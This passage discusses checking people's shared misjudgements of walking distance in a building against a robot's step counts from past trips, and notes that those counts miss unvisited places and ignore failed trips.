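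Questions with known answers are a better test of shared mistakes, particularly when the place closest in a straight line isn't the closest on foot. Some of these answers can come from the robot's experience. If it has often walked to a doorway from two places, its step counts show which place is closer, and a designer can ask people the same question. If most of them get it wrong, they are probably overlooking something about the building. This check can't cover places the robot hasn't reached, and step counts from successful trips, like DDL's distances, ignore the failures.
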